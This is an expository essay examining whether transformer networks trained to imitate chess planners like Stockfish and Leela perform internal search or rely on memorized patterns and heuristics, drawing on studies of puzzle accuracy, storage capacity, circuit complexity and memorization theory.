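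Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, as Ruoss and colleagues stress. AlphaZero and Leela learned by playing against themselves, and AlphaZero's network trained on 44 million games, compared with 10 million for the largest student. Both also receive the game's history, while the students receive little more than the current position. The students can't detect an approaching draw by repetition, so the researchers' program had to check for repetitions separately.

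The gap in each row shows that Leela's policy network doesn't do everything its tree search does, but the network could still be doing a smaller search internally. A program that searches three moves ahead would also benefit from an outside program that searches much further.

### Newer Leela networks

Networks have since come closer to their planners without added search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself. In those games, another Leela network guided a search of 600 positions per move. The new network's design accounts for the chessboard's geometry, so it can easily relate a rook's square to the squares a rook's move away.

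The new network reached a rating of 2374 with a single forward pass per move, on a scale where the largest student of Stockfish is fixed at 2299. It used less than a fiftieth of that student's computation per move. When a program used the network's value estimates to compare all legal moves, it reached 2466. The single-pass result suggests that a network can play this well without the one-move comparison, though the comparison adds 92 points.

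Monroe and colleagues report agreement rates only for much smaller test versions of their networks, with about 4 million parameters or fewer. These predicted the search's moves with 56.6 to 58.5 percent accuracy. They note that the highest possible accuracy is well below 100 percent, because Leela's games contain deliberate randomness and some positions have several best moves. The best design in this comparison was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the simplest but 83 Elo points stronger, which suggests that small differences in agreement can matter a great deal in play.

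In tests by Miłosz and colleagues, the 191-million-parameter network solved 93.9 percent of a general set of 100,000 puzzles, but only 60.0 percent of those that Lichess rates at 2400 or above. They also tested it on forced mates of different lengths. A mate in five requires five correct moves in a row, so the solve rate would fall with length even if every move were equally difficult. The last column corrects for this by dividing each solve rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. The result is a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move, assuming the rest of the puzzle is a typical shorter mate.

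| Length of forced mate | Complete solutions | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The network's accuracy falls steadily as the mate gets longer, even after the correction. A planner with enough time would solve all of these puzzles, so the network fails to match a planner here.

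Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve the network by having it play against itself without search. They argue that a search's visits are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. After about 2,000 training steps, the versions that stayed close to the original network solved about 81 percent of mates in four, up from 77 percent, but gained at most 17 Elo points.

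Another version, trained on puzzles alone, solved 96.8 percent of the general set but lost 258 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore not a reliable measure of how well a network matches a planner in general, because a network can get better at solving puzzles while its play in ordinary positions gets worse.

### Predicting human players

People plan too, though less consistently than Stockfish, and researchers have tried to predict their moves with and without added search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players of a different skill level. They tested the networks on new games, leaving out the opening moves and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The best Maia network predicted 52.9 percent of moves. Versions of Stockfish with different search depths matched between 33 and 41 percent, and Leela matched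 at most 46 percent.

Limiting Stockfish's search depth made it play worse, but the deepest version was still the best at predicting human players' moves at almost every skill level. Adding a tree search to Maia lowered its prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This suggests that a network predicts human planners best without added search.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the result depends on how the search works. They used the same kind of Monte Carlo tree search as Leela, with Maia's move probabilities $P(a\mid x)$ as its starting point. Such a search approximately finds the move probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

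$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(x,a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a P(a\mid x)\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The first sum rewards moves that lead to good positions, and the second penalizes departures from the moves that people usually play. The weight $\lambda$ increases with the constant $c$ in the search formula, so raising $c$ keeps the search closer to human play and reduces the influence of its own evaluations.

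With 50 simulations per move, the best setting raised accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for players around 1100. With the smallest $c$ that Jacob and colleagues tried, accuracy for the weaker players fell to 47.4 percent. The earlier search had probably moved too far from human habits. In Go, the best setting raised accuracy at predicting professionals' moves from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. *Maia-2*, the paper on a later model in the same series, also acknowledges that search can improve such predictions.

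Jacob and colleagues suggest that search improves predictions more for stronger players because those players plan more deeply. The improvements are small, however, compared with the gain in playing strength. With some settings, the network with search won more than 90 percent of games against the same network without it, and also predicted human moves better. Adding a lot of planning can therefore change how often a network's choices match a player's by only about a percentage point.

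Monroe and colleagues later did better without search. Their largest network, Maia-3, has 79 million parameters and predicted 57.1 percent of human moves in a set of 884,049 positions. Allie, an earlier network with 355 million parameters, had reached 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with it. Maia-3 improved most for very strong players, beating the best earlier result without search by up to 5 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues had found search most useful for these same players. A better network can apparently make up for the lack of added search, either by recognizing more patterns or by doing more calculation internally.

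Human moves are a weaker test than Stockfish's because the positions came from blitz games, in which people have little time to calculate and rely more on habit. People are also inconsistent, and Monroe and colleagues think accuracy in predicting weak and average players may already be close to its ceiling of about 50 percent. Smaller versions of Maia-3 predicted 55.4 percent of moves with the seven previous positions and 54.0 percent without them. Previous positions may reveal a player's plans or weaknesses, which helps predict that player's moves but is not evidence of search.

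### What the remaining errors allow each view to claim

People who expect the network to search internally can fairly say that the match needs explaining, because a few simple rules would not solve 95 percent of puzzles or find most mates in five, and few of the puzzle positions occurred in training. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm can be distilled into a transformer, but their experiments support this only as a claim about the transformer's outputs.

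The largest network trained to imitate Stockfish plays chess well without a programmed search. Like a deep Q-network, it outputs an estimate for each move, although it learned from Stockfish instead of from rewards. This result bears on the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that a plain deep Q-network would plausibly need something like a tree search to play chess well. Defending that claim now requires showing that the network performs a search internally.

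The students' errors are consistent with cached heuristics, but they can't establish even the weak form of the defenders' reply, since a student that searches badly would make the same errors. The students lose to other programs through occasional tactical blunders, and Leela's newer network does worst on long forced mates. Stored patterns should fail in these positions. The best of the small students has an error rate of 37 percent, which is also easy to reach without searching if most of the teacher's moves follow familiar patterns.

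The gradual decline over longer mates fits the middle view, in which look-ahead weakens with distance. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' turns, which is beyond the seven that Cruz considered close to the limit for an older Leela network. Yet the newer network finds the first move in roughly three quarters of cases. It may look further ahead than the older one, or the first move may often be a natural-looking check that it can find from stored patterns without calculation. Longer mates are probably also rarer in the training games, so a network that relied entirely on stored patterns could show the same decline.

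A network can also rank the right move highly and still play a wrong one. Miłosz and colleagues found that the solution was the newer network's second choice in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed. Some of these failures may resemble the older network's forgotten puzzles. A network's error count is therefore a poor estimate of how much look-ahead it does.

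## How much of a planner's work a network of fixed size can store

A student network's size rules out some of the methods it could be using, although its errors don't reveal which one it uses. The number of parameters limits how much information training can leave in the network. A lookup table needs very little calculation but a lot of storage, so this limit makes it less likely that students memorize their planners' choices. The number of layers limits how many calculations can build on each other during a forward pass, which makes it less likely that students copy their planners' searches, since even a short search program needs many calculations in sequence.

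### A bit count for chess

The largest set of best-move labels in ChessBench covers 527,633,465 positions. A position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a label takes up to $\log_2 30\approx 4.9$ bits to store. It takes that many if all the moves are equally likely and no label helps to predict another. Storing every label independently would then require

$$527{,}633{,}465\times\log_2 30\approx 2.6\text{ billion bits}.$$

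Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the largest network trained on Stockfish's output, which has 270 million parameters, can store about 0.97 billion bits, enough for a little over a third of the labels.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Best moves for 528 million positions, stored independently | 2.6 billion |
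| Capacity of 270 million parameters at 3.6 bits each | 0.97 billion |
| Capacity of 270 million parameters at 2 bits each | 0.54 billion |
| Raw size of 270 million parameters written as 16-bit numbers | 4.3 billion |
| Best moves for all legal chess positions, stored independently | about $2.4\times10^{45}$ |

The largest student had an even bigger task, because Ruoss and colleagues trained it on 15.3 billion winning percentages. Each percentage falls into one of 128 bins and so takes up to 7 bits, for a total of up to 107 billion bits. That is about 100 times what the network can hold, so it could not store each percentage independently. However, the percentages in a position are closely related, so together they contain far less information than this total.

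The last row of the table uses the estimate from Tromp (2025), *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Tromp built a set of $8.7\times10^{45}$ positions that is guaranteed to include every legal one and drew two million at random. For each, he and his collaborators found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game can. About 5.5 percent were legal, which gives an estimate of about $4.8\times10^{44}$ legal positions. A complete table of best moves would need more than $10^{36}$ times the network's capacity. Many of these positions are strange, with several promoted pawns. Daniel Gourion proved that fewer than $4\times10^{37}$ arrangements of pieces are possible without promotion. If the true number is anywhere near that bound, a table of only those arrangements would also be far too large for the network.

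### How solid the estimate is

Morris and colleagues measured capacity with data that contain no patterns. They trained transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. A network can predict such a sequence better than chance only by storing it. If $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained network gives to sequence $x_i$, the information it has stored about $N$ sequences is

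$$704N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(-\log_2 p(x_i)\big),$$

which is the number of bits in the data minus the number someone would still need to write the data down with the network's help. As the researchers added sequences, this total rose to a ceiling and stayed there. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks that used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for networks that used 32-bit numbers. Doubling the raw space therefore added only 9 percent.

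These networks had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the result to chess means extrapolating to a network more than 13 times as large and assuming that it was trained as thoroughly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies and found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The largest network trained on Stockfish's winning percentages received each one fewer than three times. It received each position about 77 times, though usually with a different move, so 3.6 bits per parameter is probably too high an estimate for this network.

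However, both figures describe what training achieves in practice, not logical limits. The only strict limit is the raw size of the parameters, and 4.3 billion bits would be enough for all the labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists have proved that about $\sqrt N$ parameters can memorize $N$ facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the chess labels, this comes to around 23,000 parameters, but each would have to carry more than 100,000 bits, which no practical network can do.

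Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorize up to 49,920 random facts, such as which object goes with a given subject and relation. With careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each subject also had its own row of parameters in an input table, which held 99 percent of all parameters in the largest test. When the researchers counted every parameter, capacity leveled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. A student network for chess reads the board as a string of 77 characters from a small alphabet and has no separate row for each position, so it can't rely on a table that grows with the number of positions.

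### How much structure the network has to find

At the capacities researchers have measured, a network with 270 million parameters is too small to store all the labels in a pure lookup table, so it has to exploit regularities to reproduce them. A mixture of crude patterns and stored moves could be enough. The network's 0.97 billion bits come to 1.84 bits per label, which can distinguish between three or four equally likely moves. If simple patterns narrowed the choice from 30 moves to three or four, the network could in principle store which of them Stockfish picked in every training position. This calculation ignores the space needed for the patterns themselves, and at 2 bits per parameter the patterns would have to narrow the choice to about two moves.

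A smaller student, a behavioral cloning network with 9 million parameters, is a better test because researchers trained it on best moves. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 32 million bits. Storing its 55 million training labels independently would take 270 million bits. If it stored as many labels as possible and guessed the rest, it would match the teacher in about 15 percent of its training positions. Even an ideal code, which accepts some errors to cover more labels, would match only about 29 percent. The student matched the teacher in 56.7 percent of test positions, most of which it had never seen, so it must have learned regularities that extend to new positions.

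Morris and colleagues observed a similar shift towards regularities in networks trained on ordinary text. These networks stored particular passages until their capacity was full, and their predictions on new text improved only after that. One explanation the researchers give is that a full network has to share information between examples.

Tic-tac-toe shows how much structure can shrink a table. Of the 19,683 possible entries, only 5,478 are legal boards, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and only 765 remain if rotated and reflected boards count as the same. Symmetry helps much less in chess, where it reduces the number of positions by at most a factor of about four. Most of the savings there have to come from patterns that usually hold but have exceptions, such as recapturing a piece.

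### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Complexity theorists study how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of its input. They describe a calculation done in layers as a circuit of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays the same as the input grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input size. The circuits may include threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1.

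Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallelism, which is a deliberate design choice that makes large-scale training possible. Any architecture that is equally parallel will probably have similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later gave a proof that covers far higher precision than any real network uses.

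Chess on an $n\times n$ board is far outside TC⁰. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, if no rule ends games after a certain number of moves without progress. A computer can solve every problem in TC⁰ in polynomial time, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can play perfectly on boards of every size. Part of the difficulty is that games on large boards can be extremely long. *Chess God's number grows exponentially* (Shitov, 2014) constructs pairs of positions for which the shortest sequence of legal moves from one to the other grows exponentially with $n$.

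The proofs don't settle the question for ordinary chess, because they concern what happens as $n$ grows, and in ordinary chess $n$ is always 8. An 8×8 board has finitely many positions, so a circuit with only a few layers could play perfectly in all of them, though it would need more than $10^{44}$ gates. One group of gates would recognize each position and another would output the stored move. A student also has an easier task than perfect play, since it only has to predict what Stockfish finds in a limited time.

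### Most functions need enormous circuits

The practical question is how many gates a circuit needs to reproduce a planner's choices on the ordinary board. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed by counting that almost every function needs a huge circuit. There are $2^{2^n}$ ways to assign a yes or no answer to every string of $n$ bits. To build a circuit with $s$ gates that take two inputs each, an engineer chooses one of 16 operations for each gate and connects its two inputs to other gates or to the original bits. There are therefore at most

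$$\big[16\,(n+s)^2\big]^{s}$$

such circuits. With 20 input bits, circuits of 15,000 gates can compute at most about $2^{476{,}000}$ different functions, out of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$. A function picked at random will almost certainly need a larger circuit, and the required size roughly doubles with each additional bit. By the same count, a typical yes-or-no question about legal chess positions needs more than $10^{42}$ gates.

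The function that a planner computes is very unusual in this respect. Stockfish spends about 1.5 seconds on a position when it examines each of 30 moves for 50 milliseconds. In principle, an engineer could unroll any program that runs for that long into a circuit with not many more gates than the number of basic operations the program performs, which is far fewer than $10^{42}$. So Shannon's argument doesn't rule out a network that stores Stockfish's choices, although it does rule out one that stores an arbitrary choice for every position.

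The total amount of arithmetic doesn't limit the student either. One forward pass of the largest student takes about 43 billion operations, counting roughly two per parameter for each of 79 input tokens. Evaluating 30 moves takes more than a trillion, which is probably more than Stockfish performs in 1.5 seconds on one core. But the student does this work in only 16 layers, whereas Stockfish performs billions of steps one after another and uses the results from one line of play to decide which line to examine next.

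A network that can't proceed in this way would soon run out of room if it tried to examine all the lines at once. The main activations of the largest student contain $79\times1{,}024=80{,}896$ numbers at each layer. At one number per square, the roughly 900 positions possible after two moves would take up 57,600 numbers and just fit, but the 27,000 possible after three moves would need 1.7 million. A network can probably pack positions more tightly than this, and a student that evaluates a given move has already taken the first step down the tree. Still, each further move multiplies the requirement by 30. Any internal search more than a few moves deep must therefore be selective, and it needs good heuristics to pick the few lines worth following. The middle view predicts this mixture of search and heuristics.

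### Whether the most economical circuit would search

Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, but they call this speculative and don't offer a proof.

The conjecture has some appeal because circuits have no loops. A short program can examine 30 moves by running the same evaluation 30 times, but a circuit that examines them all at once needs a separate copy of the evaluation for each move. Search therefore makes a program shorter but a circuit larger, so a designer trying to minimize gates would look for a rule that leads directly to the answer.

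The conjecture is less convincing for problems that have no such rule. Suppose the input lists 30 moves and their payoffs, and the circuit has to output the move with the highest payoff. Every payoff can matter, so even the smallest circuit has to compare them in some way. That refutes the conjecture only if choosing the largest number in a list counts as searching for an objective.

Even if the conjecture is true, we can infer little from it about trained students, since they aren't the smallest possible circuits. An engineer fixes the number of layers and parameters before training. Gradient descent then lowers the loss for a network of that size, and leaving layers unused doesn't lower it further. If a small search in the spare layers improves the predictions, nothing in training favors a method that uses less of the network.

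### Adding layers to a chess network

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much depth matters by training small students with different numbers of layers. They adjusted the width so that all the students had the same number of parameters:

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
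| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

The researchers suggest that a transformer may spread the repeated steps of a search over its layers, so deeper networks can look further ahead. They conclude that depth matters up to about 16 layers. Nobody has explained why the student with four layers did worse than the one with two. A bad training run may be the cause, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

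Storage can't easily explain the large improvement from two layers to 16, because the number of parameters stayed the same. Morris and colleagues found that networks with one layer and networks with eight stored similar amounts, between about 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers. Basareh and colleagues found that adding layers of a fixed width increased storage less than proportionally. The chess students with more layers must have used their parameters for something that takes several sequential steps. This could be look-ahead, or it could be recognizing complex patterns, with later layers combining what earlier layers have detected.

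The leveling off after 16 layers is also ambiguous. It might mean that further sequential steps don't help to predict Stockfish, but the deepest students were also the narrowest, so the loss of width may have canceled out the benefit of depth. The full-size students with 136 million and 270 million parameters allow a rough check, because they have the same width but 8 and 16 layers respectively. Doubling the number of layers raised the tournament rating by only 40 points, from 2259 to 2299, even though it also doubled the number of parameters. Quadrupling the width at 8 layers, from 9 million parameters to 136 million, raised it by 234 points. If these students run a search that gets deeper with every layer, the layers after the eighth add little benefit.

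### Exchanging training for search

These ratings can also be used to compare, roughly, the gains from a larger network and a longer search. Going from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 points, or about 56 per doubling in size. Searching with 400 simulations per move added 566 points to Leela's rating and 693 to AlphaZero's. That is between 8 and 9 doublings of search, or 66 to 80 points per doubling. The two rates are similar, but they come from different networks, and the gain may vary from one doubling to the next. A larger network also takes more computation to train and to run.

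In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, on small boards of up to 9×9. He then compared agents that reached the same strength with different mixtures of training and search. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the agent used no tree search.

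If the same rate applied to chess, which Jones did not test, an agent would need about 160 times as much training to play equally well without 400 simulations per move. The extra training would be worthwhile for someone who expects to run the agent billions of times, but not for someone who wants to play a single game. Jones's result also supports the idea that computation during training can replace search during play, at least in small games. But the rate is the same whether the additional training produces better heuristics or a better search inside the network, so we can't use it to determine which of them replaced the tree search.

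### Writing the search down

A network can get past the limit on sequential computation by writing out intermediate steps, because the last layer's output can then be fed back into the first layer. If a network with 16 layers writes 100 tokens, its final answer can depend on a chain of up to about 1,600 layers. It can also use the same parameters to examine one candidate line after another.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. With an unlimited number of written steps, transformers can simulate any computer program by recording its state and memory in the tokens they write. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) covers an intermediate case. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result, transformers that can write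 a polynomial number of steps solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Even a polynomial number of steps would not be enough for perfect chess on boards of every size. These proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them.

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lucas Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers on mazes and Sokoban levels solved by A\*, a standard program for finding shortest routes. Some of the transformers learned to write only the solution. Others learned to write a record of the search before the solution, including which positions A\* considered and what it estimated for each. Those trained on search records did better, even with networks 5 to 10 times smaller and a tenth of the training data.

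After further training on shorter records that still led to the best solution, a model solved 93.7 percent of new Sokoban levels in the fewest possible moves. Its searches took up to 26.8 percent fewer steps than those of A\*, so it had learned to do more than copy the program's records.

Training on search records gives a network more sequential computation for each solution and much more information about how the planner works. This comparison doesn't separate the two benefits, and a network trained only on a planner's final moves gets neither. The transformers trained on solutions alone did worse, which suggests that a planner's search is hard to recover from its answers, although those transformers could still predict many solutions.

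### Which planners a network can cache

Stockfish's program is a short description of its choices, but a student network can't use it as it stands because it takes billions of sequential steps to run. The compression argument for internal search should therefore count a planner's choices as compressible only if a procedure that fits in the network's parameters can produce them within the network's layers.

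Some planners have very short programs but make choices that a network of fixed size can't store. For example, if a hash of the final position determines a game's payoff, similar positions have unrelated payoffs. A planner can play this game well by trying every continuation and comparing the results. If there are only 30 continuations, a large enough network might compute all the hashes in parallel and pick the best. With a million continuations, that network would be too small to do this, and there would be no patterns for it to learn instead. It could store answers for particular positions up to its capacity, but it would have to guess in new ones. By contrast, a handful of rules covers all the choices of a tic-tac-toe planner.

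Chess lies between these extremes. The student with 9 million parameters shows that many of Stockfish's choices follow from regularities that a small network can store. The largest student is 30 times as large but still falls short of Stockfish, so some of the choices don't fit even into that network, at least with the training it received. The regularities may include short look-aheads as well as patterns on the current board. Calculating storage can't distinguish the two, because following one or two lines for a few moves takes few parameters and few layers.

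Structure in a planner's choices also helps only if the network learns it during training. Basareh and colleagues tested this with facts that partly follow from one another, such as sibling relations, which hold in both directions. Networks could memorize these facts with a smaller width than they needed for random facts. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier researchers had done, the structured facts required networks just as wide as the random facts did. A student may therefore fail to match its planner because of its training, even when a network of the same size could have stored what it needed.

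## What memorization contributes

The largest network trained to imitate Stockfish is too small to store every answer in its training data, but it could store some of them. A stored answer helps if the same position comes up again. It may also help in similar positions, where it is hard to distinguish from a learned pattern.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by comparing networks trained with and without a particular case. Let $S$ be the training set, $h(x_i)$ the student's answer to case $i$, and $a^*(x_i)$ the recorded answer. The degree to which training memorizes the case is

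$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{\text{trained on }S}\big[h(x_i)=a^*(x_i)\big]-\Pr_{\text{trained on }S\text{ without }i}\big[h(x_i)=a^*(x_i)\big].$$

If students trained with a position pick the teacher's move 95 percent of the time, and students trained without it pick that move 20 percent of the time, the position scores 0.75. A simple recapture would score close to zero, because students can learn the same response from thousands of other positions. The score measures how much the student depends on one case, but not how widely it applies what it learned from that case. A student might learn an unusual sacrifice from a single game and then find it in new games.

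### Why rare types reward memorization

Feldman divides cases into types, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. He assumes that a learner may not be able to predict a type accurately until it has seen an example. If the frequencies of the types have a long tail, a training set of $n$ cases will contain many types only once. Some of these types will almost never recur. Others have a frequency of around $1/n$, and together they make up a substantial share of new cases. A learner can't tell the two groups apart from one example of each type, so it must memorize examples from both to predict the second group accurately.

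Suppose that a fifth of the test cases belong to types seen once in training (the accuracies are invented):

| Type of case | Share of test cases | Accuracy without memorizing | Accuracy with memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen many times | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Seen once | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| All cases | 100% | 78% | 92% |

Memorization adds 14 percentage points here because general patterns hardly help with the rare types. If general patterns were right in 60 percent of the rare cases, memorization would add only 4 points. It would add nothing if each stored answer worked only for the exact case it came from and that case never recurred.

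Feldman proves a lower bound on what a learner loses by failing to fit such cases. In its simplest form,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best achievable error}+\tau_1 M,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $M$ is the expected number of one-of-a-kind training cases that the learner gets wrong, $\alpha$ is the frequency of a type, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training cases and 50,000 types, and the $i$-th most common type has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 percent of the training cases are one of a kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable error is about 15 percent, and the error of a learner that doesn't fit its training data well is about 7 percentage points higher.

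The factor of 0.47 means that types seen once in the training data are only about half as common in new data, because many of them turned up by luck. They would make up a fifth of the test cases only if about 43 percent of the training cases were one of a kind, so the table above describes a distribution with a very long tail.

The theorem concerns labels that a learner can't work out from other cases. A planner's choices follow from a program, so a student that could run the program would have nothing to memorize. But Feldman also allows for labels that follow a simple rule that is computationally too hard to find. Stockfish's choices may be like this for a student with too few layers to run the program. For such a student, memorization can therefore substitute for internal search in rare positions.

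### Experiments that remove or suppress stored cases

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. Testing them directly would mean retraining a network many times without each example, which would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70 percent of the images. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

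In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorized images were more useful than average, even though some were outliers or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorized training image made networks much more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of the 888, only one training image had this effect. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.14 to 45.38 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent,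 and the 888 images account for nearly all of that loss. Each memorized image therefore helped networks classify one or a few very similar test images and had little effect on the rest.

The strongest effects nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs of the same scene, so they provide little evidence about rare types. But more than 80 percent of the effects were weaker, and most of those involved similar-looking images from different sets.

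Memorization can also reduce test accuracy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and penalized the network if a small added layer could predict that label from its activations. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images. The penalty also stopped helping on ImageNet when they trained on only a small part of the dataset, and it left networks unable to predict classes with few training examples. They suggest that memorization helps where data are sparse and hurts where data are plentiful.

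The improvement on ImageNet is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty partly moved memorization from the last layer to earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization in every layer, test accuracy did not improve. Their results on sparse data fit Feldman's theory better. ChessBench's half a billion positions include plenty of recaptures but may include few examples of a particular unusual sacrifice. If chess resembles images in this respect, memorized positions should help most with such rare moves.

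### How many test positions the students had seen

Ruoss and colleagues took their training games from one month and their test games from the next. Even so, 14.7 percent of the test boards also occur in the largest training set, mostly because many games begin with the same popular openings. The researchers kept these boards so that the test set would resemble ordinary play. Only 1.33 percent of the 10,000 puzzle boards occur in the training set.

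These repeated boards can't explain the students' results. The largest student solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles. If it solved all 133 repeated ones from memory, it still solved 95.3 percent of the others. The small student that picked Stockfish's move in 63.0 percent of test positions still matched it in 56.6 percent of the new ones, even if 14.7 percent were repeats and it got them all right. Its smaller training set probably contained fewer repeats than that.

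Ruoss and colleagues also tested what happens when training repeats common positions. They normally remove duplicates, so the starting position counts once although it occurs in every game. For this experiment, they trained another small student on positions drawn as often as they had occurred in the original games:

| Training positions | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
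| Duplicates removed | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Natural frequency | 49.9% | 48.2% |

They attribute the difference to the greater variety of positions when duplicates are removed. They add that their students see common openings only a few times in normal training, so memorization is unlikely to explain why the students play the opening well.

The comparison is partly confounded because the test set used to measure agreement had no duplicates, so it more closely resembled the training data of the student trained without duplicates. If positions were weighted by how often people reach them, the gap in agreement would probably be smaller. The puzzles are a separate set, but they also favor that student because they consist mostly of unusual boards, which it saw more of in training.

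The drop in puzzle score also looks too large to be caused by a loss of variety alone. About six out of seven test boards were new, which suggests that natural sampling would still supply mostly different positions, so something else may have gone wrong in that training run. Even at face value, the result is compatible with Feldman's theory. Removing duplicates leaves more of the training for rare positions, and a student could use that extra training either to learn better patterns or to memorize more unusual cases.

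### New boards made of familiar parts

Ruoss and colleagues report that nearly every game reaches boards that never occurred in training, which rules out a table of exact boards as the main explanation. They conclude that this rules out memorization, but a student could store parts of boards instead.

A king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7 can often be checkmated by a rook that reaches the eighth rank. This arrangement occurs on a vast number of boards that differ everywhere else. If a board consisted of four regions with 1,000 familiar arrangements each, 4,000 stored arrangements would cover a trillion boards, nearly all of them new. A board also counts as new if it differs from a training board by one irrelevant pawn move, much like the CIFAR-100 test images that nearly duplicate training images.

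A network can combine rare parts that it has seen only once. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three images, most of them handwritten digits. Ten unfamiliar characters, each with an assigned value, appeared in only one training example each. The test examples contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. A strong penalty on large parameters, used to discourage memorization, raised the loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so the benefit depends on an architecture that keeps the parts separate.

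Chess is harder because the parts of a position interact. The rook's checkmate fails if a bishop on the far side of the board can block the eighth rank. A student network that only added up local patterns would miss the block, so it would need a further pattern for the bishop or some look-ahead.

Memorizing arbitrary answers doesn't help a network with new cases. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels give substantially different answers to new images when their initial parameters differ. The students' success on new boards must therefore come from regularities in Stockfish's choices. None of the chess studies described here measured how many of these regularities a student learned from only one or two examples.

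### Opening books and endgame tablebases

Some chess programs store exact positions near the start and the end of the game. An opening book lists good moves that people or engines worked out in advance. In the widely used Polyglot format, each entry takes 16 bytes, so a book with a million entries takes 16 megabytes. The Chess Cloud Database, an online collection of engine evaluations, contains tens of billions of positions. Even small books are useful because players tend to choose popular openings. But roughly a billion positions are possible after four moves by each player, so an opponent can easily reach one that a small book doesn't contain, and the engine then has to search.

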